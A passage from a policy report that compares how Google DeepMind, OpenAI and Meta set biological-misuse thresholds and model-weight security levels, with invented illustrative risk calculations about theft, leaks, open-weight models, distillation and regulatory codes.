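Suppose, for illustration, that would-be attackers with few resources have a one in 10,000 chance each year of stealing a model, and that having it would raise their chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Theft by these attackers would then add one in a million to the yearly risk. A syndicate might have a 2% chance of stealing the model, but if it has no interest in disease, the model might raise its chance of causing a catastrophe by only 0.01 percentage points. That would add two in a million. In both cases the biological argument for expensive security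 looks weak.

The calculation assumes that the thief keeps the model private. Google DeepMind notes elsewhere in the framework that a release of weights could let threat actors remove the safeguards, but it doesn't mention this possibility in its two-sentence argument.

The argument also depends on what "most uplift" means. In the earlier invented example, AI tripled a novice's chance of success, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points, and raised a moderately resourced state's chance by 8 points. Such a state might well be able to mount an OC3 operation. Google DeepMind's claim is therefore easier to defend if "most uplift" refers to relative gains, or if the claim assumes that very few states want these weapons.

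### What the "plus" adds

The additions to SL2 are meant to guard against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google DeepMind's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, simulated attacks by well-resourced hackers, and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour.

RAND puts both insiders and well-resourced criminals in OC3, so Google DeepMind has added measures against some of the attackers that its argument gave it a reason to worry less about. The argument explains why it stops short of SL3, but not why it goes beyond SL2. The company probably wanted some protection against these attackers without the full burden of SL3.

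In Google DeepMind's description, measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone begin at SL3. At SL2+, an insider-risk team might notice an engineer behaving oddly, but Google DeepMind doesn't promise that the engineer would need a colleague's help to reach the weights.

The company adopts RAND's goals for each level, but not its lists of specific measures. This is reasonable, because RAND warned against treating those lists as a standard. But an outsider who knows a model has SL2+ security can't infer which measures are in place.

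Google DeepMind treats insiders who misuse a model without stealing it as a separate, smaller problem, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now. Anthropic's contractors had also passed vetting, which for eleven months was the main control still working on their platforms.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the higher security level but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

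### Cyber attacks and AI research

Google DeepMind recommends the same security for two other kinds of misuse, and more for models that can speed up AI research.

| What the model can do | Security level | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but those who gain most are unlikely to manage it |
| Help with cyber attacks | 2+ | Strong states may want the model, but defenders can automate and society can adapt |
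| Manipulate people on a large scale | 2+ | The harm comes slowly, and social defences could work |
| Greatly accelerate AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to stronger models, though much of the acceleration comes from the systems around the model |
| Fully automate a team of AI researchers | 4 | A thief with enough computers could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

Google DeepMind puts biology and cyber at the same level for nearly opposite reasons. In cyber, it accepts that powerful thieves may try to steal the model but expects defenders to cope. In biology, it relies on the thieves being weak, and doubts that defenders would cope if a stolen model reached someone able to use it for an attack.

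The AI research thresholds could also protect against biological misuse. A model has only one set of weights, so one that crosses an AI research threshold should get SL3 or SL4 security whatever its biological rating. But a model that is dangerous in biology and not especially good at AI research would stay at SL2+.

All of these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind says that its own security may often exceed them. The company can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if its security still matches or exceeds what others apply to similarly capable models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. So the framework doesn't rule out releasing a model openly after it passes the biological threshold.

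The exception makes some sense, because guarding a model achieves little if anyone can already download an equally capable one. But it compares a company's security with that of other developers, who may be careless. A company could satisfy it by matching a rival whose weights would be easy to steal, even if nobody has stolen them yet.

### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. OpenAI worries that such a model would make terrorist attacks by non-state actors more likely and more frequent.

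A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a novel threat comparable to the agents that the US public health agency considers most dangerous. OpenAI thinks that spreading this ability could cause millions of deaths and that society would have few defences. A model is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

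The condition about automated laboratories does not specify an adversary, and there is little need for it to do so. If a machine did all the skilled work, a user's training would matter much less than access to the machine. On Zhang's six-attribute scale, the infrastructure rating would matter more and the domain knowledge rating less. A wealthy group like Aum, which lacked the right specialists, would gain more from such automation than a graduate working at home.

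OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The anthrax letters of 2001 and the Rajneeshee poisonings fall well below this threshold. The epidemics Righetti considers, with at least 10,000 deaths, are above it.

OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, points out that it could be 0.01% or all of them. Righetti's group of STEM graduates includes about 20 million people. Enabling 0.01% of them would mean 2,000 people, which would barely change his estimate. Enabling 10%, the figure in the laboratory test he proposed, would mean 2 million.

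The critique also considers biological misuse relatively low-stakes for models that people can use only through the developer's product. It expects that somebody would notice small-scale misuse first, and the developer could then withdraw the model. A developer could not withdraw stolen weights, however. Early misuse can also go unnoticed, as it did when Aum's biological releases made nobody ill.

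OpenAI also uses biological tests as indicators of chemical weapons risk, because it thinks biological threats could be more severe. This saves effort, but it is open to Hersman and Nelson's objection that tests about viruses can miss the help a model gives with other weapons.

### Why the focus falls on novices

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. One is that the danger is "net new", meaning the same kind of actor could not have achieved the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has almost the same criterion, and OpenAI says Meta's earlier framework partly informed its own.

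The "net new" criterion covers novices more easily than states. The Soviet Union made biological weapons for large-scale release without AI, so a similar state doing this again would not be a net new outcome, but a graduate doing it would be. A smaller state that could not previously have made such weapons might also qualify, as might an expert with a novel weapon.

This is a sensible way to find out what AI has changed, but it can miss dangers that AI increases without creating. If a model made an existing state programme twice as fast, the outcome might not be new, even though many more people could die.

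### What OpenAI requires at High and Critical

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High capability threshold must have strong security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company uses it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any when it published version 2.

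OpenAI does not specify which kinds of thieves its security should stop at either threshold, and it gives no RAND security level. An appendix lists security controls that OpenAI describes as illustrations, not a definitive checklist. Its clearest statement about adversaries is that the approach to Critical models must withstand malicious actors inside or outside the company, which could mean anyone from a lone hacker to a foreign intelligence service.

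OpenAI therefore justifies protecting a High model by citing the danger of more frequent terrorist attacks, but it does not justify any particular amount of protection. Google DeepMind's argument may be wrong, but its premises are clear enough for critics to challenge.

OpenAI's testers use versions of a model that rarely refuse, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They match their methods to the access OpenAI expects people to have, and the framework gives retraining a model as an example for when OpenAI plans to publish the weights. A thief could also retrain a stolen model, so tests of a closed model may understate how much theft would add to the risk if they leave out retraining.

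OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This last requirement is stricter than Google DeepMind's exception, which only requires matching others. But if the other developer has published its model's weights with no effective safeguards, almost any protection would meet the requirement, and OpenAI would be constrained mainly by the other conditions.

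### High in biology since July 2025

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to GPT-5 the following month. The laboratory trial run that summer, with models from about the same time, found no significant benefit for novices.

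OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any model is Critical in biology. It has come closer in cyber security, where it said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that a new model had Critical capabilities. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

Later that month OpenAI began changing its safety rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) lists more monitoring during development, earlier safeguards, tougher protection in the later stages of training, and more research on how models reason. None of these changes alters the biological thresholds. No replacement for the April 2025 framework appears to be public, so its definitions of High and Critical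 are still the ones to use.

The episode gives some idea of how OpenAI would apply the halt rule to biology. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. But it does not appear to have published an update by August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that the new model, Astra, was Critical in cyber security. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI paused many Astra-related projects until they could meet a tougher security standard, and stopped one kind of training for two weeks. This response was substantial but narrower than halting all development. A model near the Critical threshold in biology might get similar treatment, and its weights would need protecting during the pause.

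OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has its own risk tiers for CBRN weapons and a chapter on security. OpenAI (2026) says it explains how the company's practices fit Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release.

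### Meta's three grades

Meta published version 2 of its framework in April 2026. It describes three biological and chemical outcomes, each with its own kind of adversary.

| Outcome | Who the model would help | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Obtain known weapons of medium impact, or make a weak attack more harmful |
| CB 2 | Well-resourced groups with high skill | Produce weapons as harmful as the worst known ones |
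| CB 3 | Groups with extensive resources and high skill | Develop a novel, high-impact biological weapon much faster |

(Meta's CB 1 and CB 2 are different from Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.)

CB 2 covers skilled people who want a known weapon, a case that OpenAI's two thresholds leave out. Iraq's scientists were in roughly this position, and so were Aum's, though their training was less suitable. OpenAI's High threshold would apply to many of the same models, because a model that helps trained biologists will often also help novices. But the novices in the laboratory trial struggled to get accurate answers from models, and a trained team might have got much more from the same models.

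Meta says it considered both state and non-state actors. None of the three grades mentions a state, though a government programme would fit the description of CB 3.

### How Meta uses the grades

Meta does not apply stricter rules to a model that helps with CB 3 than to one that helps with CB 1, as a framework like OpenAI's would. It rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios, whichever adversary the scenario involves. Testers use the grades to decide what to look for, and a separate scale of Moderate or lower, High and Critical determines what Meta must do.

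Meta classes a model as Critical if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. A model is also Critical if releasing it could make possible a scenario that otherwise would not be, and Meta cannot reduce that risk. For biology, Meta's examples of how a model could be dangerous before release include theft of its weights.

This makes the boundary between High and Critical hard to draw. If a model would help a small cell when released without safeguards, it would help the cell just as much if someone stole the weights and passed them on. Meta's choice between High and Critical must then depend on how likely theft is, but Meta gives no figure for that likelihood and doesn't say which kinds of thieves to consider.

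The security requirements are similarly general. A High model needs tighter control over access to its weights and protections against theft and tampering. A Critical model needs tighter access controls under the supervision of senior managers, "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Only Critical models have this qualification, even though the danger is greatest there. Meta promises a baseline of protection against internal and external threats but does not specify a RAND level. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a model from April 2026, includes a section on weight security, so readers may learn more from the reports on individual models than from the framework.

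Version 2 lowered the threshold for a High rating but loosened the restrictions on High and Critical models. The first version was mainly concerned with models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario. A substantial contribution is now enough, so more models should count as High. But the instruction for a High model has changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a Critical one from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". In either case, Meta must first show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", which is fair for the threshold but not for the instructions.

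Meta's baseline could also let risk build up. Its uplift studies compare people using the new model with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. If ten successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth, the chance would end up more than six times as high, but each study would show a gain of only 20%. A comparison with OpenAI's 2021 baseline would show the whole increase. Meta does use a fixed baseline without AI when it decides which outcomes belong in the framework, but the baseline it uses to measure uplift may rise with each new model.

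### What this implies for open weights

Meta assumes that an adversary can use a closed model only through the product, and may try to get around its refusals. An adversary with an open-weight model can also change its behaviour through further training, so when Meta is considering an open release, it trains the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate the most help anyone could get from it.

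The skill grades provide little reassurance once a model's weights are public. A well-resourced group is better able to retrain a model than a small cell of beginners, but the cell can download a version that somebody else has retrained. Meta therefore has to consider how the most capable users could modify the model and how the least capable could use the modified version.

Meta's framework allows open release of a model rated High only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower and withstand the adversaries Meta expects. Refusals that users can train away would presumably not meet this requirement. In practice, Meta could probably release the weights only of models that are rated Moderate or lower without safeguards, or from which it has durably removed the dangerous knowledge.

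Meta's numerical example shows why refusals alone would not be enough. Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time against typical attempts to defeat the safeguards. Up to 60% of the answers in the harder test could therefore be unsafe. Meta may set higher thresholds for more capable models, and it can also monitor how a closed model is used. xAI's limit is answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, though the companies use different tests.

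When rating a model Moderate, Meta may also consider barriers outside the model, such as an attacker's lack of money, restricted materials or a laboratory. This is realistic, but if those barriers later weaken, Meta can't withdraw an open model as it could a closed one.

Meta has already used the framework for an open model, which it released in August 2026. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as Moderate or lower. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. A stronger model is a harder test of the policy, because Meta has to judge what people will be able to do with it for as long as copies remain in use.

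### The three policies side by side

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 | Version 2, April 2026 |
| Biological adversary | Actors with low to medium resources | Novices at High, experts at Critical | From small low-skill cells to groups with extensive resources |
| Weight security | SL2+ | Strong controls at High; at Critical, development halts until a standard exists | Tighter access controls, with no RAND level |
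| Thieves considered | Insiders and well-resourced non-state actors | No class attached to the thresholds | Internal and external, with no class named |
| Reason for the security | Theft could be very damaging, but those who gain most are unlikely to manage it | More frequent terrorist attacks at High, millions of deaths at Critical | The model could contribute to a catastrophe if stolen or altered |

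## Matching security levels to biological adversaries

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind derives a security level from the people its models would help. The same approach works for the other adversaries in this survey. The first step is to identify how each would get a capable model, and the second is to identify which protection would make that harder.

The table below is this report's own synthesis, and no developer or standards body has adopted it. The fourth column gives the RAND security level that should stop the adversary from stealing a model directly. The last column gives the lowest level that would noticeably reduce the adversary's chance of getting a model it couldn't otherwise use, including one that someone else leaked.

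| Adversary | Likeliest route to a capable model | Safeguard that bears on it | Stops its own thefts | Lowest level that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | A subscription to the developer's product | Refusals, filters and monitoring | SL1 | SL3 |
| Lone expert | The product, or an open-weight model | Identity checks and monitoring | SL1 | SL3 |
| Laboratory insider | An employer's account, perhaps with looser filters | Logging, a second reviewer, vetting by the laboratory | SL1 | SL3, with little effect |
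| Small group | The product, or an open-weight model | Monitoring, and checks by suppliers | Up to SL3 | SL3 |
| Moderately resourced state | An open-weight model adapted by its own engineers | Removing dangerous knowledge before an open release | SL3 or SL4 | SL3, or SL4 if it has a leading hacking service |
| Top cyber power | Its own model, or a stolen one | Weight security, deterrence and diplomacy | SL4 for routine operations, SL5 for top priorities | SL4 |

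A lone novice, such as the biology graduate with a subscription, is OC1 at most, so even SL1 should keep her out of a developer's systems. She could get the weights only if someone else published them first. Criminals and insiders seem most likely to do that, and RAND puts both in OC3, so a developer would need at least SL3 to reduce the chance of the weights reaching her this way.

Expertise in biology doesn't make a lone actor better at hacking, so the security level stays the same, but a different product safeguard is useful. Experts' questions look like ordinary research, and a filter strict enough to stop a malicious expert would also block many honest ones. Knowing who is asking helps more. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity checks as a safeguard because they create accountability, though it classes them as experimental and notes that they raise privacy concerns.

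A laboratory insider may already have an account with looser filters that an employer arranged for legitimate work. Logging and a second reviewer could catch misuse of the account. The laboratory's vetting also helps, though the Forum warns that it may not predict who will turn malicious. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, some insiders need so little help that no level of security for model weights would change much.

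When the adversary is a small group, SL3 guards against leaks by others, and also against the group itself if it is rich enough to hire hackers, as Aum was. A group also has to buy materials, so suppliers who check their customers are another obstacle. The Forum suggests that AI developers could share what they learn about misuse with companies that make synthetic DNA.

A moderately resourced state has the most to gain from an open-weight model, which it can run in private. The developer of a closed model can do little about this. It can refuse customers from sanctioned countries, but sanctions lists, as the Forum points out, don't correspond perfectly to actual threats. Securing a closed model's weights matters if the model is well ahead of the open ones. The security level needed then depends on how skilled the state's hackers are. They might be no better than a criminal syndicate or among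 the best in the world.

A top cyber power can probably build a capable model itself. If it tries to steal a foreign one anyway, SL4 should stop most of its routine operations, but RAND doubted in 2024 that anyone could yet stop its top-priority ones.

The last column of the table hardly varies. Once a model is dangerous in biology, SL3 is roughly the lowest useful security level against almost every adversary listed, because they would all benefit from the same leaked copy. Google DeepMind's SL2+ comes close to this, but doesn't include a commitment to stop one employee from accessing the weights alone.

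### Two rules for choosing a level

Google DeepMind's argument generalizes to a "user rule", under which a developer secures a model's weights well enough that the people the model would help most can't steal them. For a threshold about novices, this rule gives SL1 or SL2, and Google DeepMind adds a margin above that.

The alternative is to secure the weights against the strongest plausible thief, regardless of whom the model would help, because anyone can use leaked weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to this approach for novel weapons, because it bases its recommended security level, roughly SL4, on the strongest plausible attackers.

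The user rule and the thief rule both rest on assumptions that are too simple. Developers who follow the user rule assume that thieves will keep the model to themselves, or that a leaked copy will soon be no better than what anyone can download. Those who follow the thief rule assume that stolen weights will probably become public, or that the thief wants a weapon. Weights have leaked before, but the most capable thieves are intelligence services, which would probably keep a stolen model secret. When the concern is misuse by novices, the thief who matters most is the one most likely to publish the weights.

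The choice of rule makes little difference when the threshold concerns states. Anthropic's former CBRN-4 threshold covered moderately resourced state programmes, and the same state might both steal the model and use it. In that case, both rules lead to something like SL4. Meta's CB 3, which covers groups with extensive resources, is similar.

The rules differ most on thresholds for novices, such as Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's critical level. Much of the danger at these thresholds comes from the number of people with access, which a leak increases. The user rule is therefore adequate only if leaks are rare or the model's lead over open-weight models is short. If neither is true, a developer should protect against the most likely leaker, which requires SL3. The full thief rule would require SL4 or more, mainly to stop thieves who would not publish the model.

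OpenAI's Critical threshold is harder to place. The user rule would again give a low level, because the threshold concerns experts, who may be no better than novices at stealing weights. But OpenAI thinks spreading the ability the threshold describes could cause millions of deaths, so even a small chance of a leak is a good reason to use the thief rule.

For known weapons, Anthropic recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft, which seems to follow the user rule. But it also asks developers to argue that small teams will not become significantly more dangerous "via theft of model weights". That wording could include teams that use weights stolen by someone else, so a developer who took it literally would have to consider leaks too, and might conclude that precautions against opportunists were not enough.

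### An illustration with invented inputs

The calculation below compares the importance of leaks with that of failures of the product's safeguards. Its inputs are invented, except for the harm from unrestricted access, which is the 12,000 extra deaths a year that Righetti expects if AI coaches novices and nobody adds safeguards. His figure covers lone actors only.

Suppose that product safeguards fail for 10% of would-be attackers. That leaves 1,200 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and a 20% chance that stolen weights become public. The yearly chance of a leak is then 2%. If a leak gives everyone unrestricted access for a year, it adds 240 expected deaths. (Strictly it adds 216, because a tenth of attackers had already got past the safeguards. The rest of the calculation ignores this.)

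The leaked copy does extra harm only while it is better than the models anyone can download. If open-weight models catch up in four months, the figure falls from 240 to 80.

The product figure stays at 1,200 deaths if the developer keeps releasing better models, because customers always have access to a model that is ahead of the open ones, whereas a stolen copy doesn't improve. If the developer never replaces the model, safeguard failures matter for only four months, and the product figure falls to 400. A leak then matters only if it happens within those four months, so the leak figure falls to about 13.

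After the open models catch up, we would still expect the 12,000 deaths every year, but they would no longer depend on what the closed developer did.

| Case | Safeguards fail for | Chance of theft | Becomes public | Lead over open models | Deaths through the product | Deaths through leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 20% | 12 months | 1,200 | 240 |
| Open models catch up quickly | 10% | 10% | 20% | 4 months | 1,200 | 80 |
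| Every stolen copy becomes public | 10% | 10% | 100% | 4 months | 1,200 | 400 |
| Very strong product safeguards | 0.5% | 10% | 20% | 4 months | 60 | 80 |
| Weak security | 10% | 50% | 50% | 4 months | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Weak security and a long lead | 10% | 50% | 50% | 12 months | 1,200 | 3,000 |

Leaked weights pose a greater risk than the product when the chance of a leak, multiplied by the lead in years, exceeds the share of attackers who get past the product's safeguards. With a 2% chance of a leak, that share must be below one in 150 for a four-month lead, or below one in 50 for a one-year lead. A developer that improves its product safeguards should therefore expect weight security to become the larger remaining problem, even if that security has not worsened.

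The size of Righetti's estimate doesn't affect the ranking. His reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths instead of 12,000, and using the lower figure would halve every number in the last two columns.

The 10% failure rate may understate the remaining risk, because the people who get past a safeguard are not a random sample. Righetti's data imply that the 8% of STEM graduates who would persist for a year account for 63% of that group's successes. If patience also helps people defeat safeguards, a product that stopped everyone except the most persistent 8% might leave about 7,600 deaths instead of 1,000. This strengthens the case for fixing the product first.

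Suppose criminals and insiders have a 3% chance a year of stealing the weights and a 60% chance of publishing them if they do, while states have a 7% chance of stealing them and a 3% chance of then losing control of them. These figures give the same 10% chance of theft and 2% chance of a leak as before. Criminals and insiders then account for about 72 of the 80 deaths from leaks, and states for about 8. If SL3 stopped all the criminals and insiders, going on to SL4 would prevent at most another 8 lone-actor deaths a year.

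The case for SL4 therefore depends on what states would do with their own copies, which Righetti's estimate leaves out. The rough calculation in the section on states gave a rise of 0.27 percentage points in the yearly chance of a large attack. If such an attack killed a million people, that would be 2,700 expected deaths a year. Multiplying this by a 7% chance of theft and a four-month lead (a third of a year) gives about 63 expected deaths, close to the figure for leaks. This is probably too high, because the 0.27 points assumed that AI helped every state programme, while a state that steals a model and keeps it secret helps only its own. But if a model could help a state design something far worse than existing weapons, the deaths per attack could be much higher, and theft by states would account for most of the expected deaths. That fits Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 for novel weapons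 but not for known ones.

### Open-weight models

How far a model leads open-weight models affects every estimate of the harm its theft would cause. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged by four months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the thesis that proposed the six-attribute scale, reports an earlier Epoch estimate of six months to a year.

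These are estimates of general ability, and the gap in biology may differ. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran in August 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. On questions about tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

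On that evidence, somebody who stole OpenAI's closed model in August 2025 would have gained almost no advantage in laboratory troubleshooting. But one test can't show that the models were equal across all of biology, and they are all now out of date. Closed developers have since released much stronger models, so their lead may have grown, but it may also have shrunk. Meta's Moderate rating for Muse Glimmer, its open model of August 2026, is reassuring about that model but doesn't show how far ahead the closed ones are. To choose a security level, a developer would need to run its biological tests on the best open models of the same month.

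An open release can do more harm than a theft. If a company publishes a model without lasting safeguards that can coach novices as well as Righetti's scenario assumes, unrestricted access is certain rather than 2% likely. In the illustration, this raises deaths from 80 a year to 12,000. Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restrictions on open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use them.

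Google DeepMind expects its recommended security levels to benefit society little unless the whole field adopts them, and it may relax them once similar models are public. But a developer can't predict when public models will reach similar capabilities in biology. A sensible compromise would be to protect a model most strongly while it is ahead of open models, and to give biological risk less weight in security decisions only after tests show that an open model has caught up.

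### Distillation

No level of weight security stops distillation, because someone copying a model this way needs only its outputs. A company could secure its weights at SL5, and much of the model's ability could still appear in a downloadable copy a few months later.

Anthropic once included distillation in its security standard for less capable models. It dropped the commitment in October 2024 because those models had not reached dangerous thresholds, but noted that distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

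Product safeguards help against an adversary who trains a copy of a model on its outputs, because the copy learns little from refusals. The copy might still pick up general skill at reasoning about experiments, which developers can't remove from the product without making it useless to scientists.

If distillation is one reason open models catch up so quickly, stopping it would lengthen closed models' lead and make their weights more attractive to steal. In the illustration, a lead of eight months instead of four would double the expected deaths from leaks, from 80 to 160. A developer that gets better at preventing distillation therefore has more reason to invest in weight security.

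Developers might also use distillation as a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to train specialised models that are good at tasks such as medical diagnosis but lack the knowledge needed for weapons. It's unclear how well this would stop someone from rebuilding the missing abilities, and a developer would have to maintain a separate model for each use.

### Trusted access for biologists

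Strict filters hinder honest biologists, who may need answers about dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines or diagnose patients. Trusted-access programmes, such as Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users, reduce this problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified researchers than on other customers. The Frontier Model Forum describes a gradual version, in which a few research partners use a new model under close monitoring before the developer gives wider groups access.

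Such a programme lets a developer set different safeguards for the first three rows of the matching table. Novices get strict safeguards, while experts get looser ones if they give their names and accept monitoring. The programme may also keep scientists from switching to open-weight models, as the Hugging Face investigators did when commercial filters blocked their work.

However, the people who qualify are also the ones best able to misuse the answers. PhD biologists account for about three quarters of the risk in Righetti's baseline. But at his rate of intent, 0.3 per million a year, a programme with 10,000 of them would have about one member attempt an attack every 330 years. This assumes that members are typical of PhD biologists. People with harmful aims might be more likely to apply, and vetting might turn some of them away.

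Someone else misusing a member's account may be the larger risk, because it doesn't depend on the members' intentions. The Forum says reliable verification can be complex and may create barriers for legitimate users. A university in a rich country can easily vouch for its staff, while an independent researcher or a small laboratory elsewhere may find it much harder to prove they are legitimate. If the barriers are too high, those scientists will use open models, which nobody monitors.

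Trusted access also weakens one argument for releasing weights. Researchers often want open models because closed ones refuse their questions, and a good programme would give them the answers without giving anyone a copy of the model. It would not help researchers who need to retrain a model or keep their data entirely private.

### The cost and delay of SL4 and SL5

Public sources give little idea of what the highest security levels cost. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research and acknowledges that this "may have substantial innovation costs", but gives no figure. Much of the burden would probably be slower work rather than spending on equipment, since researchers would have less access to the models they study.

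Righetti values 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each, which gives a rough idea of how much biological protection is worth. In the illustration with a four-month lead, preventing all leaks would avert 80 expected deaths a year, worth about $670 million. SL3 would provide most of this value by stopping the criminals and insiders. The extra protection SL4 gives against leaks by states is worth only about $70 million a year.

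Spending that much could still be sensible for a developer, because SL4 also protects against sabotage, the loss of commercial secrets, and states that use stolen models themselves. But developers should not cite the threat from lone novices to justify SL4, and neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic recommends it for that threat.

Security upgrades can also take too long. Even the SL5 Task Force's goal allows a company six months to implement SL5. If open models were still four months behind, a company that found a dangerous capability and withheld its model until SL5 was in place would finish two months after open models had caught up. Withholding the model might also slow open models if their developers rely on distillation. For biological misuse, top-level security is therefore useful mainly if it is in place before tests show that a developer needs it.

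That requires developers to commit money based on a forecast. Governments could make this easier. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to government programmes for vetting staff and testing networks.

### What public rules ask

The EU has the most specific public guidance on which thieves a developer should plan for. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks signatories to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors their security must stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also account for the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

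The Code requires only developers who have signed it to name the attackers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies can use other ways to show that they comply, and the European Commission says that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The Code does not prescribe a RAND level or a method for choosing which attackers to defend against. Signatories could use the user rule or the thief rule, though a strict user rule would be hard to reconcile with the Code's wording. A developer worried only about novices, who can't steal weights, would still have to plan for insiders and criminals. Google DeepMind's SL2+ is aimed at both. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks don't specify a class of thief for their biological thresholds, so neither would supply a complete Security Goal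 as it stands.

Signatories report the goal to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market, with some allowance for delays. They must describe their security measures and explain how these meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of the requirements, including limits on who may enter data centres and a register of every device and location that holds the weights. Signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

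Developers also have to state the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for accepting the risk would fail, and update the report if one of them occurs. That statement would be a good place to write down assumptions about leaks, so that the AI Office knows what to watch for. For example, a company using the user rule could state that its argument depends on open models staying within a few months of its own, or on nobody having published a stolen frontier model.

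The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The four-month lead in the illustration rests on the same logic, that guarding a model is of little use when a better one is freely available. However, the exemption refers to capabilities in general. A model could be worse than an open one at most tasks and still be better at biology, perhaps because the open model's developer had filtered dangerous material out of its training data. For biological misuse, the comparison should be between the two models' biological abilities.

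American rules require less detail. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. He finds that governments have mostly enforced transparency so far, without prescribing technical measures.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlined four options for AI security. Congress could impose standards on all high-risk developers, including protection against foreign states. The government could make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. The industry could certify its own members. Or companies could continue to regulate themselves, with more help from the government. Mitch and colleagues rated legal standards as the most secure option but the most burdensome for industry, and self-regulation as the least secure and least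 burdensome.

A leak from one company reaches the same novices as a leak from another, so the least secure developer with a leading model largely determines the risk from stolen weights. Federal purchasing rules and voluntary certification might not cover that developer. Legal standards would cover it if it were American, but no American policy would bind a foreign company that publishes its weights.
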